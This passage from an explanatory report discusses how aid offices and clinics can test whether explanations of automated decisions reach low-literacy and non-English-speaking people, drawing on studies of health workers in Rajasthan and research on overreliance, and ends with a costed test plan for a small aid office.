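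The legal experts interviewed by State and colleagues used different criteria. They considered whether a person could use the explanation to exercise their rights, whether the person could understand the decision from the explanation alone, whether the explanation was complete, and whether a serious decision called for more information. An advice centre can turn each of these into a test question. But the experts were answering as a bank's advisers, and the herders and dealers were choosing to use a tool. People refused by a model may want other information, so a tester should ask them what they want to know before showing them any explanation.

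### Speech, language, phones and connections

Speech is often the best form of explanation for people who read little. In the jaundice study, more than 60 percent of the workers had finished high school, yet they rarely read the text beside a picture unless someone asked them to. A health worker in Rajasthan told Sehgal and colleagues that she liked a talking chatbot because small print on a phone was hard to read.

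Someone who has to remember a deadline or show the reason to an adviser needs more than a spoken explanation, so the office can also leave a printed slip or a recording. Peixoto and colleagues tried written and graphical explanations with three Canadians, two of them blind and one with low vision. All three got a better overall understanding from the simplified versions than from the detailed ones. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when software read the row headings aloud. Three people are too few to support firm conclusions, but an office can easily write its reasons in short sentences that a screen reader or a relative can read out.

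Translation can change an explanation's meaning. In the jaundice app, the closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophecy". One worker concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. That reading was safer than most. To catch harmful changes in meaning, an office can have a second person translate the text back and ask a few local people what it means. Units need the same check. A farmer who is paid at harvest may not know her monthly income, and "nine out of ten", shown with ten stones, may be clearer than "90 percent".

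Many people share a phone with their family, so a text message about a refusal could reveal a debt, a pregnancy or an HIV test to a husband or an in-law. The office should ask applicants in advance how they want to hear the details, and otherwise send only a neutral request to call or visit. One worker in Rajasthan described keeping a private phone line open for women who could not speak freely at home.

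Explanations that exist only in an app may reach few people. Of the 20 workers in that study, 19 had heard of a WhatsApp chatbot that answers health workers' questions, but none had used it in the previous month. They mentioned their workload and the cost of mobile data. Network problems also disrupted four of the 20 sessions with the researchers' own chatbot. Paper, ordinary phone calls and recordings stored on a staff member's phone are less likely to fail this way.

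### When someone else explains

A person who knows both the system and the community can answer questions that a leaflet does not cover. Effoduh describes a women's health organisation in Tanzania that used AI to interpret ultrasound scans. Some women became worried when the software reported a possible problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment from one scan to the next. Local midwives and health specialists asked the developers for training, then explained the results in Swahili, described possible errors and told women when they needed a follow-up. Effoduh says this improved the women's understanding and trust, but gives no measurements.

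Intermediaries also make mistakes. In the Rajasthan study, an actor phoned each of the 20 health workers, pretending to be a woman who needed advice on contraception or sterilisation. Like people who explain AI models, the workers had to pass on technical information to someone with worries of her own. When callers had heard that a contraceptive injection could disturb menstruation, some workers denied it, although this is a well-known side effect. One worker twice told a caller with a nine-month-old baby that another pregnancy would do no harm, but later described the risks correctly in her interview. Estimates of the recovery time after sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months.

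Some of the advice amounted to pressure. Workers often answered worries about housework or a disapproving family by repeating the health risks, and in most calls they never asked what the woman wanted. India pays these workers a fee for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, which gives them a reason to pressure women. A benefits clerk with a target for closing cases has a similar reason to discourage appeals.

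Small losses at each step add up. If staff understand 90 percent of the explanations and pass on 80 percent of those correctly, and applicants understand 75 percent of what they correctly hear, then applicants understand only 54 percent of the explanations. The office should therefore test what applicants know after hearing an explanation, rather than what staff know before giving it.

An aid office can also use test callers, as Sehgal and colleagues did. With an ethics board's approval, they asked workers for consent only after the call and deleted the recording if a worker declined. An aid office doesn't need such secrecy. It can tell staff that test callers will phone sometime in the next three months, and use the results for training instead of discipline.

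### Do explanations make wrong outputs more convincing?

One well-supported objection to giving explanations at all is that they increase trust in the output whether or not that trust is warranted. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation regardless of whether it was correct.

The tone of the advice also matters. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 health workers in Rajasthan four versions of a chatbot that gave identical health advice. One was neutral, one reported what other health workers usually do, one told stories in the voice of a fellow worker, and one spoke for the health department. Workers liked the stories best, but often trusted that version even when its advice was wrong. They liked the health department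 version least, but it made them pause and check, and they were better at telling right advice from wrong when they used it. These differences grew when the official guidance clashed with local conditions.

The finding is mainly a warning against choosing the version that people like most. It does not mean that every office should adopt an official tone. Health workers deal with the department every day and know that its rules don't always fit, but a claimant who is afraid of the welfare office might accept anything it says.

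Withholding explanations would not remove misplaced trust, because many of the workers in the jaundice study trusted the app as they would a thermometer. Some explanations can also reduce misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made them less likely to accept the AI's mistakes when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze alone.

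People can also decide on an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared simple explanations with designs that forced people to think first, including this one. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. This result is consistent with the one from Rajasthan.

The usual danger for decision subjects is that they find the reason convincing and don't appeal against a wrong refusal. Stating the recorded facts, such as the number of children, protects against this better than a bar chart of feature scores, which gives them nothing to check.

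### A test plan for a small aid office

Suppose an aid office uses the invented means test and prints the formula in its refusal letters. It wants to replace the formula with a spoken explanation that gives the one-sentence rule and then the facts the office has recorded about the household.

The office first tries the new version on five people and fixes whatever confuses them. If 40 percent of applicants would misread a phrase, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the five will misread it. If only 10 percent would misread it, the chance falls to 41 percent.

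It then invites 40 other recent applicants, including 16 who cannot read. It draws lots separately among readers and non-readers, so that half of each group gets the new explanation and half gets the old letter, which an interviewer reads aloud to those who need it. The interviewer should have no say over grants. Participants hear at the start that the session tests the explanation, not them, and cannot affect their own case. All the households in the tasks are invented.

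| Task | Material | Pass mark | Chance of passing by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Eight new households, four of which the office would refuse | Seven right | 3.5% |
| Spot errors | Eight decisions, four of them deliberately wrong | At least three wrong ones rejected and three right ones accepted | 10% |
| Act | A refusal that records two children for a family with three | The participant reports the mistake at the real appeals desk and names a document that would prove it | Very small |

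The four households that qualify could be one with an iron roof but no motorcycle, one with a motorcycle but a thatched roof, and two with both and at least three children. Someone who believes that the office refuses every motorcycle owner would then get only five of the eight right. The wrong decisions should include different kinds of error, such as a neighbour's motorcycle listed in the household's file and a refusal that contradicts the rule. The appeals desk needs a way to mark test cases so that they stay out of the live records.

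Before the tasks, the interviewer asks participants to repeat the explanation in their own words, and at the end asks whether they liked it. Neither answer counts towards the result, but the first can show why someone failed. The interviewer then points out every deliberate error so that nobody leaves with a false idea of the rules. Anyone who discovers a mistake in their own file gets help correcting it.

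The office sets its standard in advance. At least 16 of the 20 people who hear the new explanation must pass all three tasks, including at least six of the eight who cannot read. Suppose 16 pass, compared with eight of the 20 who received the formula. The gap is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 28, so the new explanation is probably better. But its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. If those who passed were 11 of the 12 readers and five of the eight non-readers, the explanation has failed the office's standard, even though the total was high enough.

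The 45 sessions take eight days, at 45 minutes each and six sessions a day. The test costs 500 dollars: 200 for an interviewer at 25 dollars a day, 225 for participants' time and travel at 5 dollars each, and 75 for translation and printing. An office that cannot afford this should at least do the first five sessions.

A clinic can adapt the plan for nurses who use diagnostic software. It should use closed cases with known laboratory results, never false outputs about current patients. Suppose six nurses each judge 20 cases. The software is wrong in half of them, and each nurse sees an explanation for half of the wrong outputs and half of the right ones. If the nurses accept 18 of the 30 wrong outputs that come with an explanation and 12 of the 30 that come without, the explanations may be making them trust wrong outputs more. The sample is too small to prove this, so the clinic should pool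 its results with those of other clinics. Nurses may also be more alert in a test where half the outputs are wrong than on an ordinary day.

The remedy depends on which task people fail. If they cannot predict decisions, the office should rewrite the explanation and test it on new participants, since the old ones have already learned the rule. If they can predict decisions but miss errors in the recorded facts, the interviewer can ask for their own facts first and then read out the recorded ones. If they spot the error but get no further, the problem is probably the appeals desk, the travel cost or the deadline, and better wording won't help. If people pass after hearing a recording of the explanation but fail after hearing the same explanation from staff, the staff need training.

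If two rewrites fail, the office should stop relying on applicants to catch its mistakes. Instead, a staff member should go through the recorded facts with every household before a refusal takes effect.
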